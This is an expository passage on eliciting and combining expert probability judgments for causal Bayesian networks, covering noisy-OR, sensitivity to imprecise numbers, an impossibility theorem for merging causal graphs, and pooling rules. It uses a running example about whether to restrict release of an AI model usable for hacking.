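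Marinescu and Wilson also generated random decision problems and measured how much a decision maker would lose by picking one of the tied plans at random. When all the outcomes were gains and each step on the scale was a factor of two, the typical loss was under 10% of the best possible value. It rose considerably with steps of twenty and two hundred. The best of the tied plans was nearly perfect in these problems, but the decision maker cannot tell which one it is. When the outcomes included both gains and losses, the errors were spread over two or three orders of magnitude, especially on the coarser scales. The random problems did not include steps of ten, so the 10% figure applies to a much finer scale than the one most people mean by "order of magnitude".

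In the hacking example, rounding to powers of ten hides both the benefit and the cost of restricting release. With exact numbers, the restriction saves $25 million a year. In powers of ten, the chance that many groups use the model has rank 0 with or without the restriction, because 50% and 25% are both above 10%, so the restriction appears to achieve nothing. Its cost drops out too, because any sum below $1 billion counts as negligible beside a billion-dollar loss. The two options therefore tie whether the restriction costs $1 or $900 million.

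Influence strengths given as powers of ten are useful for separating the causes that matter from those a thousand times too small to matter. They are too coarse for choosing between actions that change a risk by a half or a third, and many realistic policies have no larger effect than that.

### One number per cause

Experts can also give proper probabilities, but fewer of them. If an effect has five yes-or-no causes, its conditional probability table has 32 entries, while noisy-OR needs only six numbers: one for each cause and a leak, which is the probability that the effect happens for some reason outside the graph. Noisy-OR assumes that each cause present has an independent chance of producing the effect, so the effect is absent only if all of those causes and the leak fail to produce it.

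In a new version of the hacking example, the leak is 0.001 and the influence strengths are 0.1 for widespread criminal use (U) and 0.01 for slow patching (D). When both causes are present, the probability that all three routes fail is 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.890, so the probability of a billion-dollar attack (I) is 0.110.

Suppose the experts have misjudged one of the numbers by a factor of ten. If D should be 0.1 instead of 0.01, the answer rises to 0.191, which is less than double. If U should be 0.01 instead of 0.1, the answer falls to 0.021, about a fifth of what it was. If the leak should be 0.01, the answer is 0.118. The result depends mostly on the largest number, so the group should spend its time on that one. But if U is 0.01, D matters just as much.

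Multiplying U by ten would make the attack certain, which is absurd, so factors of ten are a clumsy way to describe errors in large probabilities. Henrion prefers odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 10%, and ten times those odds is 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

The experts also have to know which causes each number excludes. In Henrion's version, an expert is asked for the chance of an attack when many groups use the model and no other listed cause is present. That chance includes the leak, so the formula has to divide the leak out, which changes the answer in the example from 0.110 to 0.108. *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (Laskey, 2013) writes out the other version, in which the leak is a separate factor and the number for U is the chance of an attack from U if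 nothing else could cause one.

The gap is trivial here because the leak is tiny, but it grows with larger leaks. If the leak is 0.3 and an expert gives 0.4 for a cause, the probability with that cause present is 0.4 on the first reading and 0.58 on the second. Panel members who read the question differently will appear to disagree about the world. Large leaks are likely in a subject where nobody claims to have listed all the causes.

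Some experimental evidence suggests that when a process follows the noisy-OR rule, people judge it more accurately by giving the noisy-OR numbers than by filling in the whole table. The version that keeps the leak separate seemed to work better than Henrion's. But this evidence doesn't show how accurate people are when the rule's assumption is false.

### When causes do not act separately

Under noisy-OR, two causes together never raise the chance of an effect by more than the sum of their separate increases. The first section's table breaks this rule. It gives the chance of an attack as 1% with neither cause, 5% with widespread use alone, 4% with slow patching alone and 20% with both. An analyst who used noisy-OR to calculate the last figure from the other three would get 7.9%. The overall chance of an attack would then fall from 7.5% to about 4.5%, and the yearly saving from restricting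 release would fall from $25 million to about $10 million. The lower saving would lead to the wrong recommendation, even though the experts' three answers were correct.

Noisy-OR fails when each cause makes the other worse, as when criminals with a good tool do much more damage because known flaws stay open. It also fails when one cause blocks another, or when something outside the graph makes several causes succeed or fail together. In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) consider the assumption that causes act separately usually too strong to represent what experts believe about complex systems. They suggest putting causes that affect each other's influence in the same group. Each group gets its own small table, and only the groups have to act separately. Five yes-or-no causes split into a pair and a trio need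 4 + 8 = 12 numbers, compared with 6 for noisy-OR and 32 for the full table.

Before going that far, an analyst can test each suspicious pair of causes by asking one extra question, "What is the chance if both are present?" If the answer is close to the noisy-OR figure, she can keep that figure.

How much a simplified table loses in practice varies. For one symptom in Henrion's apple network, the loss of fine root hairs, five judgments replaced eighteen, and the largest difference from the pathologist's own table was 0.15. In *Structural Refinement*, Drury and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison using a network of heart-disease risks, which its builders had fitted to about 205,000 Spanish health records. They took the table for anxiety, which has four causes and 24 numbers, and found the closest approximation that each kind of simplification allows. Dividing their total errors by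 the 24 rows gives the average error per row:

| Simplification | Numbers needed | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|
| One rule sorts all combinations of causes into two classes | 2 | 5.3 points |
| Two causes merged into one | 8 | 2.1 points |
| Every cause acts separately | 9 | 2.3 points |
| One cause dropped | 12 | 2.7 points |
| Causes grouped, and the groups act separately | 14 | 1.5 points |

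An error of 2 points can be large relative to the true probabilities in this table, many of which were low. Noisy-OR is a more restricted form of the rule in the third row, so its error can be no smaller than 2.3 points. These are the best possible fits, chosen by a computer that had the true probabilities. An expert would have to find the right rule and numbers without them, so the errors in a real elicitation would be larger.

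Dropping one cause gave a worse result than merging two, even though it used more numbers and the researchers chose the cause whose removal hurt the fit least. If time is short, asking which causes work together may be more useful than asking which one to leave out.

### When rough numbers are enough

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, ran the best-known test of how much precision matters. They used three networks for diagnosing diseases of the liver and bile ducts, the largest with 245 variables, and generated artificial patients with known diseases. Then they randomly altered the networks' probabilities and measured the average probability the networks assigned to the correct diagnosis.

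Even at the lowest of the three error levels, about a third of the altered probabilities had odds more than ten times too high or too low, so a probability of 10% could easily become 1% or 53%. Yet the diagnoses got only modestly worse, except that performance fell sharply when the highest level of error was in the leaks or the diseases' initial probabilities. At the lower levels, errors in the links between diseases and symptoms did the most damage. They made the networks miss diseases that were present, while errors in the leaks produced false alarms. Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right variables and relationships matters much more than measuring them precisely. They also mention an earlier comparison on diagnosing faults in a machine, in which kappa rankings did about as well as ordinary probabilities when faults were rare.

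Part of the explanation is that having many test results usually almost settles a diagnosis. With all the evidence available, the networks gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.978 before the researchers distorted the numbers, and an answer that close to certainty is hard to shift. The other part is the scoring method, which averages the probability given to the true diagnosis. The researchers give the example of a disease whose true probability, given the symptoms, is 70%. If one system always answers 70% and another answers 100% or 40% at random, each half the time, both get the same average score, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58.

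A patient would prefer the first system. Suppose a doctor treats whenever the stated probability is above 50%. With the first system she always treats and is right 70% of the time, while with the second she treats half the time and is right 50% of the time. Henrion and colleagues argue that decisions should be at least as robust as diagnoses, but in their own example the decisions get worse while the score stays the same. They acknowledge that their score can reward wrong probabilities, and that they tested random errors, not the systematic biases that psychologists find in human judgment.

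Van der Gaag and Renooij's later study, *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013), found much less robustness in a real medical network for judging how far a cancer of the oesophagus has advanced. Two specialists helped build the network, which contains 932 probabilities. Using the records of 156 patients, van der Gaag and Renooij changed the probabilities one at a time and found that up to 826 of them could affect the result for a given patient. For one patient, the result depended heavily on the probability that a lung X-ray looks positive when the cancer has not spread to the lungs. Changing it by one percentage point would change the probability of the most advanced stage by about seven. They conclude that sensitivity may vary from one application to another.

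Small probabilities like this one often cause the trouble, because a small absolute error in them is a large relative error. In Henrion's apple network, the weather records made cold damage in the region 95% likely, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist put the chance of no reports after real cold damage at 2.5%, which reduced the probability of damage to 33%. If he had said 10%, the probability of damage would have been 67%. Those two answers differ by only 7.5 percentage points but by a factor of four, and the difference matters so much because the weather records conflict with the lack of reports. Henrion also warns against answering 0 or 1 when 0.01 or 0.99 would do. No later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

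### Errors along a chain

All of these networks infer a disease from its symptoms, whereas a scenario model predicts an outcome from its causes. Henrion and colleagues warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive to errors than their diagnostic ones. A diagnosis can draw on dozens of test results that all bear on the same disease, so one bad number has little effect. Forecasting something new may require multiplying several probabilities, with no observation to correct any of them.

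Suppose a disaster requires four steps, each with a probability of about 10% given the previous one. The chance of disaster is then about 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that each of the four estimates has an independent error with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three. When probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of independent errors. The standard deviation of the result is therefore the square root of 4 × 0.5², or one order of magnitude. There is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

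Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic. If the experts share an outlook that makes them overstate every step by a factor of three, the result is too high by a factor of about a hundred. Averaging the experts' numbers would not help, since they are all too high.

Henrion appears to reach the opposite conclusion about chains. He proves that an error in a cause's probability cannot grow as it passes to the effect, because each link multiplies the error by a difference in probability, which cannot exceed one. In the hacking example, an error of 10 percentage points in the chance that the model is freely available changes the chance that many groups use it by 5 points and the chance of a large attack by half a point, and more links would shrink the error further.

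The two results are compatible, because Henrion measures changes in percentage points and the other calculation uses factors. The factor is what matters when an outcome is both very unlikely and very bad. If the first of the four steps has a probability of 30% instead of 10%, the chance of disaster rises from 0.01% to 0.03%. That is only 0.02 percentage points, but it triples both the expected loss and the amount worth paying to avoid it. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, that amount rises from $100 million to $300 million.

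Whether a rough model is good enough depends on how close the costs and benefits are. If the $25 million saving from restricting the hacking model could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true saving is probably between about $8 million and $80 million. That is precise enough to approve a $1 million restriction and reject a $500 million one, but for a $20 million restriction the group needs better numbers.

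An analyst can find out which numbers to improve before asking experts for better ones. Laskey describes a quick calculation of how much a small change in each number would change the result, but it can mislead when errors are large. In the cancer network, one scan had a false-positive rate of 7%, and a small change from that value had little effect on the result for one patient. At 2%, the effect would have been about nine times as large. Laskey therefore suggests using the calculation to find the numbers that could matter, then asking the experts for the highest and lowest reasonable values of each and working out the result at both. If the recommended action is the same throughout the range, the group can stop arguing about that number, although changing two such numbers together may still change the decision.

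## Combining causal graphs that conflict

When experts draw different causal graphs, an analyst usually wants a single graph for calculations. She can keep every arrow that any expert drew, keep only the arrows they all drew, or take a vote on each arrow. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) apply these rules to the example of an aid agency that wants to predict famine, and find a serious defect in each.

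### Three simple rules

One expert thinks that poor harvests cause famine, which causes political conflict. Another thinks that famine causes conflict, which causes poor harvests. A third thinks that conflict causes poor harvests, which cause famine.

| | A to B | B to C | C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (A to B to C) | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 2 (B to C to A) | no | yes | yes |
| Expert 3 (C to A to B) | yes | no | yes |
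| Votes in favour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Although none of the experts drew a cycle, all three arrows win their vote, and together they form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. Keeping every arrow produces the same cycle. Keeping only the shared arrows leaves none, so the combined graph shows no connection between harvests, famine and conflict, and all three experts would reject it.

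Keeping only shared arrows is less cautious than it sounds, because a missing arrow is a strong claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. In the hacking example, one expert thinks that the model's availability (M) drives criminal use (U), and another thinks that the groups leak the model, so they share no arrow between M and U. On the resulting graph, restricting release has no effect on criminal use, which only the second expert believes.

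### An impossibility theorem

Bradley and colleagues list four conditions that a good rule should apparently meet, and prove that no rule, however clever, meets all four if there are three or more variables. The exact conditions use the notation V cᵢ W, which means that expert i of n draws an arrow from V to W. A rule turns each list of the experts' graphs (c₁, ..., cₙ) into one combined graph c.

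- Universal domain: the rule works whatever loop-free graphs the experts hand in. Exactly, it accepts every list (c₁, ..., cₙ) in which each cᵢ is free of loops.
- Acyclicity: the combined graph never has a loop. Exactly, no variables V₁, ..., Vₖ satisfy V₁ c V₂, V₂ c V₃, and so on up to Vₖ c V₁.
- Unbiasedness: whether the combined graph has an arrow from V to W depends only on who drew that arrow (independence), and the rule treats "yes" and "no" alike (neutrality). Exactly, if every expert gives opposite answers about the arrow in two lists, the rule includes it for one list and leaves it out for the other.
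- Non-dictatorship: no expert gets her own graph regardless of what the others draw. Exactly, there is no i for which c = cᵢ on every list.

The famine example shows how the conditions conflict. Two experts favour each arrow and one opposes it, so following the majority on every arrow creates a loop. To avoid the loop, the rule must follow the lone dissenter on at least one arrow. Unbiasedness then requires it to follow that same expert whenever he alone supports or opposes that arrow. The full proof uses an earlier theorem about voting on logically connected statements to show that one expert decides everything. The result is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences.

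### What it costs to give up each condition

Universal domain is often the easiest condition to give up, because real experts don't submit every possible combination of graphs. If they agree on the order in which things happen, and that causes come before effects, every arrow points forward in time and no vote can produce a loop. The tuberculosis researchers got much of this protection by sorting their variables into four stages. The protection fails when experts disagree about the order, as the two experts on M and U do. Giving each variable a date restores the order, and the larger network can then include both experts' arrows.

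Majority voting is also safe if the experts can be ordered so that, for every arrow, those who drew it are all at one end. The majority's graph is then the middle expert's graph or, with an even number of experts, the arrows that the middle two share. The three famine experts cannot be ordered this way, because each is the only dissenter on one arrow, so all three would have to be at an end. An analyst can check for such an order only after the experts have answered, so she cannot count on it.

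Panda and Kosko, in *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures*, give up acyclicity and combine the experts' models as fuzzy cognitive maps, which can contain loops. They take a weighted average of the strengths the experts give each arrow, and the result is always another fuzzy cognitive map. In one of their examples, three experts have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The two with weights of 0.3 include a certain variable and give one of its arrows the full strength of 1. The average is only 0.6, because the other expert left the variable out and this counts as a zero. Averaging can also erase a disagreement. If one expert gives an arrow 0.7 and another gives it -0.7, the unweighted average is 0, as if both thought there was no influence.

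Unbiasedness has two parts, and an analyst can drop either. If she drops neutrality, she can require more than a simple majority for each arrow. With m variables, loops are impossible if each arrow needs more than (m − 1)/m of the votes. If a loop of four arrows passed with four variables, for example, fewer than a quarter of the experts would have rejected each arrow, so at least one expert would have drawn the whole loop, and none did. With 12 experts and four variables, an arrow needs 10 votes. If nine experts draw the arrow from M to U, the combined graph omits it, and the analyst reports that restricting release is useless, although three-quarters of the panel disagree.

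Without independence, the decision about one arrow can depend on the others. For example, the group could vote on the arrows in turn and skip any that would complete a loop. The famine experts would then get expert 1's graph if they started with A to B and then B to C, but expert 2's if they started with B to C and then C to A, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome. The analyst could instead look for the loop-free graph that disagrees with the experts on the fewest arrows in total. Here the three experts' own graphs tie, so she needs another rule to choose between them.

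There is still a good reason to give up independence. Suppose everyone on a panel thinks that a public hacking model makes a billion-dollar attack more likely, but one expert thinks it works through criminal groups, another through lone hackers and another through hostile governments. Each route gets only one vote, so a majority vote produces a graph in which the model has no effect, even though every expert thinks it has one. Bradley and colleagues describe this problem in general terms but offer no rule that solves it. An analyst could at least ask separately whether the model makes an attack more likely by any route, to check whether the combined graph contradicts a unanimous answer.

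The remaining option is to let one trusted expert draw the graph and to consult everyone about the numbers. Bradley and colleagues consider this acceptable in some cases. However, it discards whatever the other experts know about the structure, and Henrion and colleagues found that structure matters more than precise numbers.

### Averaging the probabilities instead

Averaging the experts' probabilities for every combination of events, while ignoring their graphs, can create a dependence that no expert believes in.

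Suppose two experts both think that widespread criminal use (U) and slow patching (D) are independent. The pessimist gives each a probability of 0.9, and so 0.81 to both together. The optimist gives each 0.1, and so 0.01 to both together. The averages are 0.5 for U, 0.5 for D, and 0.41 for both. If U and D were independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Under the averaged numbers, learning that many groups use the model raises the chance of slow patching from 50% to 82%, because widespread use suggests that the pessimist is right, and the pessimist also expects slow patching. With two equally weighted experts, the joint probability of U and D exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by a quarter of the product of the experts' differences on U and D. Here that excess is 0.8 × 0.8 / 4, or 0.16. It is zero only if the experts agree about U or about D. With the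 first section's table, the averaged numbers give a 9.4% chance of a billion-dollar attack, compared with 7.5% if U and D are independent.

The 9.4% is a reasonable forecast, because the analyst doesn't know which expert is right and news about U is evidence about that. But she would be wrong to treat the dependence as causal. Neither expert thinks defenders would patch faster if the police stopped the groups. If she added an arrow from U to D to fit the averaged numbers, she would predict a benefit that neither expert expects.

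Replacing this arithmetic average (a linear pool) with a geometric pool gives exactly 0.25 in the example. Pennock and Wellman (2013) explain in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* that a geometric pool always keeps two independent events independent if the model contains nothing else, but generally not if they share an effect. Suppose both experts now put U and D at 50% each and disagree only about the chance of a large attack when both are present, which one puts at 90% and the other at 10%. A geometric pool gives less probability to combinations that experts disagree about, so it lowers U and D to 44% each and the chance of both together to 17%, whereas independence would give 20%.

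No other rule avoids this problem entirely. Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 theorem by Genest and Wagner about problems with at least five possible states of the world. (Three yes-or-no variables already have eight.) If a rule has no dictator, and the relative probability of two states depends only on the probabilities the experts give to those states, then the rule cannot preserve every independence that all the experts accept. Genest and Wagner took such results as evidence that preserving independence is an unreasonable demand.

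The theorem's requirement may be too strong, because it covers even independences between contrived combinations of events, which no graph would show. Pennock and Wellman therefore consider weaker requirements, but they still prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that no way of combining beliefs can maintain a graph's structure, even if every expert drew the same graph. The geometric pool does preserve independences in a different type of graph, which has lines without arrowheads and joins U to D because they share an effect. That is enough for forecasting, but a policymaker cannot tell from a line which variable would respond if she changed the other.

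### Settling the graph first

Bradley and colleagues argue that combining experts' probabilities should preserve the causal beliefs the experts share. They propose settling the graph first and then combining the experts' answers separately for each row of each conditional probability table. With the pessimist and the optimist, U and D would each get a probability of 0.5 and have no arrow between them, so the probability of both would be 0.25. The aid agency could also give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict.

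Reversing an arrow can change the result of this method, even if each expert's forecasts stay the same. Suppose one expert puts M at 80% and another at 20%, and both put U at 60% if M is true and 10% if it is not. If the arrow runs from M to U, averaging row by row gives a 30% chance that both are true. If the analyst reverses the arrow and converts each expert's forecasts to match, the same averaging gives 27%. Pennock and Wellman prove that hardly any rule that works one table at a time can avoid this problem. It matters less for a causal graph, because the direction of an arrow is part of what the experts know.

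Experts who lost the vote on an arrow may still be asked how strong it is, and their answers can depend on how they read the question. Suppose the panel adopts the arrow from M to U despite the expert who thinks that the groups leak the model. The analyst asks him how likely U is with and without M. If he answers as a forecaster, he would say 60% and 10%, because a freely available model is a sign that the groups already have it. If he answers about an intervention, in which somebody changes M from outside, he would say 50% both times, because he thinks that changing M would not affect U. A colleague who accepts the arrow says 60% and 10%. Averaging the two experts' answers gives the restriction a value of $25 million a year if the first expert answers as a forecaster, and $12.5 million if he answers about an intervention.

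Bradley and colleagues also consider asking the dissenting expert to suppose that the panel's graph is correct, but they find it unclear how his answer would follow from his own beliefs. For a decision about release, the analyst should ask him about the intervention, because otherwise she would count him as supporting a policy he thinks is useless.

### Merging only what fits together

Alrajeh and colleagues merge two models only if, for every variable the models share, one model's account of that variable's causes matches the other's or adds detail to it. For example, a model in which M affects I through lone hackers is compatible with one that has a single arrow from M to I, provided that both predict the same value of I whenever somebody sets the variables they share. The merged model takes the causes of each variable from the more detailed account. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that it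 has no loops and that, with suitable assumptions about background conditions, it preserves the conclusions of both original models.

They say that their approach meets all of the impossibility theorem's conditions except neutrality, which they consider unreasonable. When two experts use the same variables, the merged model has an arrow only if both drew it, and they see nothing wrong with favouring "no" in this way. But the theorem concerns rules that produce a graph whatever the experts submit, and their approach produces nothing when the experts' models conflict, so in that sense it gives up universal domain too.

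Causal models often conflict only in part. Alrajeh and colleagues illustrate this with two models of prison radicalisation, one for Pennsylvania and one for Texas. Both models include the same three causes: the state of order in the prison, the boundary between inmates and radical communities outside, and missionary leadership inside. They differ on what determines order. The factors in the Pennsylvania model include corruption and lax management, while those in the Texas model include rapid growth in the number of inmates. An analyst can split each model into blocks and merge the compatible blocks about the boundary. An official can then use the merged blocks to consider new rules on street clothes or religious services while the causes of order are still unsettled.

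If whole models are incompatible, the policymaker assigns probabilities to the alternatives. In Alrajeh and colleagues' version of the famine example, a farming expert thinks conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. A supply expert thinks conflict causes famine directly. A corruption expert agrees with the supply expert and adds that government corruption causes conflict. The supply and corruption models are compatible, and merging them gives the corruption expert's model. The farming model is incompatible with both.

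The policymaker is 40% confident in the farming expert, 60% in the supply expert and 50% in the corruption expert. She treats these as independent probabilities and calculates, for each compatible group of experts, the chance that everyone in the group is right and everyone outside it is wrong. She then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Who is right | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
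|---|---|---|
| Only the farming expert | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only the supply expert | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only the corruption expert | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| The supply and corruption experts | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

Conflict contributes to famine in all three models, so the case for ending it holds whichever model is right. Protecting food deliveries from the fighting makes sense only if conflict causes famine directly, and the probability of that is 86%.

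These percentages are less reliable than they look. The calculation excludes the case where all three experts are wrong, which had a 12% probability before rescaling. It also treats the experts as independent. If a second farming expert joined with the same model and the same 40% rating, the probability of that model would rise from 14% to 31%, even if she had learned the model from the first. The approach also assumes that experts who use the same name for a variable mean the same thing.

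### Experts who looked at different things

An expert may leave out an arrow because she considered the influence and rejected it, or because she never thought about it. Voting and the compatibility test both treat either omission as a "no". In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2020) distinguish the two by also recording which possible causes of each variable an expert considered.

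In their example, one chemist has found that a reaction requires a combined 9 units of two ingredients in freezing conditions, 5 in cool conditions and 4 in hot ones. Another chemist studies how one of the ingredients forms, and has found that freezing conditions produce more of it. She thinks the reaction always takes 5 units, but she never considered whether temperature affects the amount. She would get that figure if she ran the reaction only in cool conditions, so his account can explain hers. The analyst therefore uses his account of the reaction and her account of the ingredient, and temperature affects both in the merged model. Under the test that Alrajeh and colleagues propose, the two models would be incompatible.

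One expert's account of a variable can explain another's only if both allow the variable the same values and the first expert considered every cause that the second did. Each result that the second model allows must also be possible in the first under some background conditions. This last requirement is easy to meet, since a model with enough adjustable conditions can explain almost anything. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore suggest counting how many different conditions the explanation needs. The chemists' example needs only one, cool temperature. Another of their examples needs 30, and they would hesitate to merge those models.

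Merging can still create a loop. If one expert draws arrows from A to B and from C to D, and another draws arrows from B to C and from D to A, neither model has a loop but the merged model does. As a quick check, Friedenberg and Halpern recommend putting all the arrows from both models in one graph. If that graph has no loop, the merged model has none either.

A panel can collect the extra information with little effort by offering "I haven't considered this" alongside "yes" and "no". An expert on criminal groups may have drawn no arrow from M to D only because she has never thought about how defenders react to the news of a public hacking model. Her missing arrow should not override the judgment of someone who studies defenders. But the analyst has to trust each expert's report of what he considered, and an expert who claims to have considered every arrow will win disagreements on questions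 he has hardly thought about.

### Keeping several graphs

These methods can reconcile the expert who thinks availability drives criminal use with the one who thinks the groups leak the model only if both accept a graph with dated variables. But a policymaker can decide without reconciling them, by working out what each action would achieve under each graph.

Restricting release would save $25 million a year according to the first expert's graph and nothing according to the second's. Suppose the policymaker gives the first graph a weight w, making the expected saving w × $25 million. A restriction that costs $1 million is worth imposing if w is above 4%, and one that costs $20 million only if w is above 80%. She may be unable to say whether w is closer to 50% or 70%, but either way the first restriction is worth imposing and the second isn't. She can also see which evidence would be most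 useful, such as a record of whether criminal groups had the model before the public did.

Keeping the graphs separate also avoids the false arrow between U and D. Averaging over the pessimist's and the optimist's graphs still gives a 9.4% chance of an attack. But the analyst calculates the effect of a police operation within each graph, and the operation doesn't make defenders patch faster in either one.

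*Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures* (2026) describes a method for eliciting several causal graphs at once, for populations in which different cases follow different graphs, as patients with different forms of a disease might. The method uses experimental design to choose questions for an expert, then combines the answers with data to infer a set of graphs. On artificial data, it recovered the graphs better with a simulated expert than without one. It still needs to be tested with real experts, who can misread questions and contradict themselves.

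A mixed population is also an easier case than a divided panel. With data on enough patients, analysts can estimate what share of them follows each graph. When experts disagree about a single situation and data are scarce, the weights can only express how much somebody trusts each account.

Alrajeh and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the policymaker, and their method includes no check on her judgment. Even if she gives every expert equal weight, she still influences the result, because each graph's weight then depends on how many of its supporters she invited. The number of possible merged models can also become unmanageable, since 20 experts form over a million subsets, although Alrajeh and colleagues expect most panels to be small.

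Merging the graphs does not avoid these difficulties. A voting threshold also determines how much each expert counts, and the finished graph does not show how close the vote was. With separate graphs, the policymaker can at least see when the weights matter. If the restriction costs $12 million, it is worth imposing only if w is above 48%, and an evenly split panel cannot settle the question for her. The analyst should then report the saving on each graph and the 48% threshold, and leave the choice of w to the person accountable for the decision.

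## Combining strengths that differ by factors of ten

Experts who accept the same causal graph can still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that criminals will use the hacking model for a billion-dollar attack within a year if it is freely available. They answer 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. An analyst who wants a single figure gets 0.1% if she takes the median and 2.2% if she takes the mean.

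### Three rules

Let p₁ to pₙ be the experts' probabilities for an event, and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 1/n.

- Linear pool: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₙpₙ.
- Geometric pool: G / (G + H), where G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × ... × pₙ^wₙ and H is the same product with 1 − pᵢ in place of each pᵢ. Dividing by G + H makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one.
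- Median: the middle answer when the analyst sorts them, or the average of the middle two if their number is even.

The rules react very differently to an extreme answer:

| | The five answers | Highest answer is 90% instead of 10% | Lowest answer is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.2% | 18% | 2.2% |
| Geometric pool | 0.26% | 0.62% | 0.026% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

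The highest answer dominates the linear pool, which changes little with how low the lowest answer is. The geometric pool is sensitive to both, and a single answer of zero makes it zero unless someone else is certain of the event. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

The best argument for the linear pool is that it gives the right probability and the right expected loss if exactly one expert is right and each expert's weight is the chance that she is that expert. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) adds that if each expert's probabilities obey the rules of probability, their linear pool does too. The geometric pool obeys them only because it is rescaled.

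The main argument for the geometric pool is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update on new evidence, provided they agree on how strong that evidence is. Suppose one expert puts an event at 50% and another at 10%, and they then learn something that both consider nine times as likely if the event occurs as if it doesn't. Their probabilities rise to 90% and 50%. The geometric pool rises from 25% to 75% in either order. The linear pool starts at 30% and rises to 79% if the analyst pools first, but to 70% if she pools afterwards.

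Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that it is not an appealing requirement when the experts start from different beliefs, and proposes a weaker one that the linear pool can meet. The example shows why a weaker requirement might be enough. Suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The first expert then gave the evidence a 50% chance of appearing and the second only 18%, so its appearance is a reason to trust the first expert more. If the analyst scales each expert's weight by the chance that expert gave the evidence, the linear pool gives 79% in either order.

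One reason to use the median is that people's estimates are sometimes wrong by enormous amounts. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates and finds that large errors are more frequent than a normal (bell-shaped) curve predicts. The mean is the best estimate if errors follow a normal curve, and the median is best if they follow a double exponential curve, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Most of the data sets fell between the two curves or close to the double exponential, so the paper recommends averaging the mean and the median.

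*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field and concludes that no rule is universally accepted or best in every case. The choice depends on why the experts differ. If the expert who said 1 in 10 may know something the others don't, the linear pool keeps that estimate's full weight in the average. If all five have the same evidence and each misjudges it by a random factor, too high as often as too low, the geometric pool or the median is a better guess, because the errors tend to cancel on a scale of powers of ten.

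### Before or after the calculation

A causal model needs several numbers from each expert, so the analyst also has to decide whether to pool the experts' numbers before or after calculating the result. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one has happened. One expert answers 0.5 for every step, and another answers 0.1.

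If the analyst averages the answers to each step and then multiplies, she gets 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. If she multiplies within each expert's answers first, she gets 0.125 for one and 0.001 for the other, which average 0.063. The geometric mean of those two results is 0.011, and it is the same if she takes geometric means step by step. (Rescaling spoils this. The geometric pool gives 0.016 step by step and 0.012 at the end.)

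Averaging by step discards the link between an expert's answers to different steps. Multiplying 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 gives the average of eight products, one for each way of choosing an expert at each step. Six of the eight mix the two experts' answers, for example by following the pessimist on the first step and the optimist on the other two, and neither expert believes any of those combinations. The gap also widens as the chain gets longer. Multiplying each expert's own answers before averaging gives a result 2.3 times higher for three steps and almost 11 times higher for six.

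Averaging by step can also give too high a figure. Suppose each of three experts gives 0.5 to one step and 0.1 to the other two, and each picks a different step for the 0.5. Multiplying the steps gives 0.005 for the whole chain in all three cases. Averaging by step gives 0.013, and taking the median at each step gives 0.001, so both methods miss the figure that all three experts share, though the experts reach it for different reasons.

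The analyst can safely average by step when an expert's answer about one step has no bearing on how far to trust her about the next. This assumption is reasonable when the experts' differences are mostly random errors, or when hackers estimate the first step and insurers the last, so that there are no links between one person's answers to preserve. The assumption is wrong when one outlook shapes all of an expert's answers. Someone who thinks that criminals are more skilled than most people realise will give a high probability to every step that depends on their skill, and if she is right about the first step, she is probably right about the others. Bradley and colleagues recommend averaging conditional probability tables row by row, which discards these links but lets the analyst give specialists more weight on their own subjects.

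In their model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues preserve the correlations between an expert's answers to different questions. They calculate the result many times with randomly drawn inputs, each time taking all the inputs from one randomly chosen expert. When they tried replacing the human panel with a language model that played five cybersecurity experts, they took a plain average of the five estimates, which discards any correlation between one simulated expert's answers.

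### Quantities and ranges

A plain average of best guesses for a quantity, such as the number of criminal groups using the model, can be far worse than any of the results above, because a guess can be wrong by any amount. In the starfish example, one wild guess spoiled the first-round average. Even without discussion, the median would have been at most 0.5, which is far closer to the truth.

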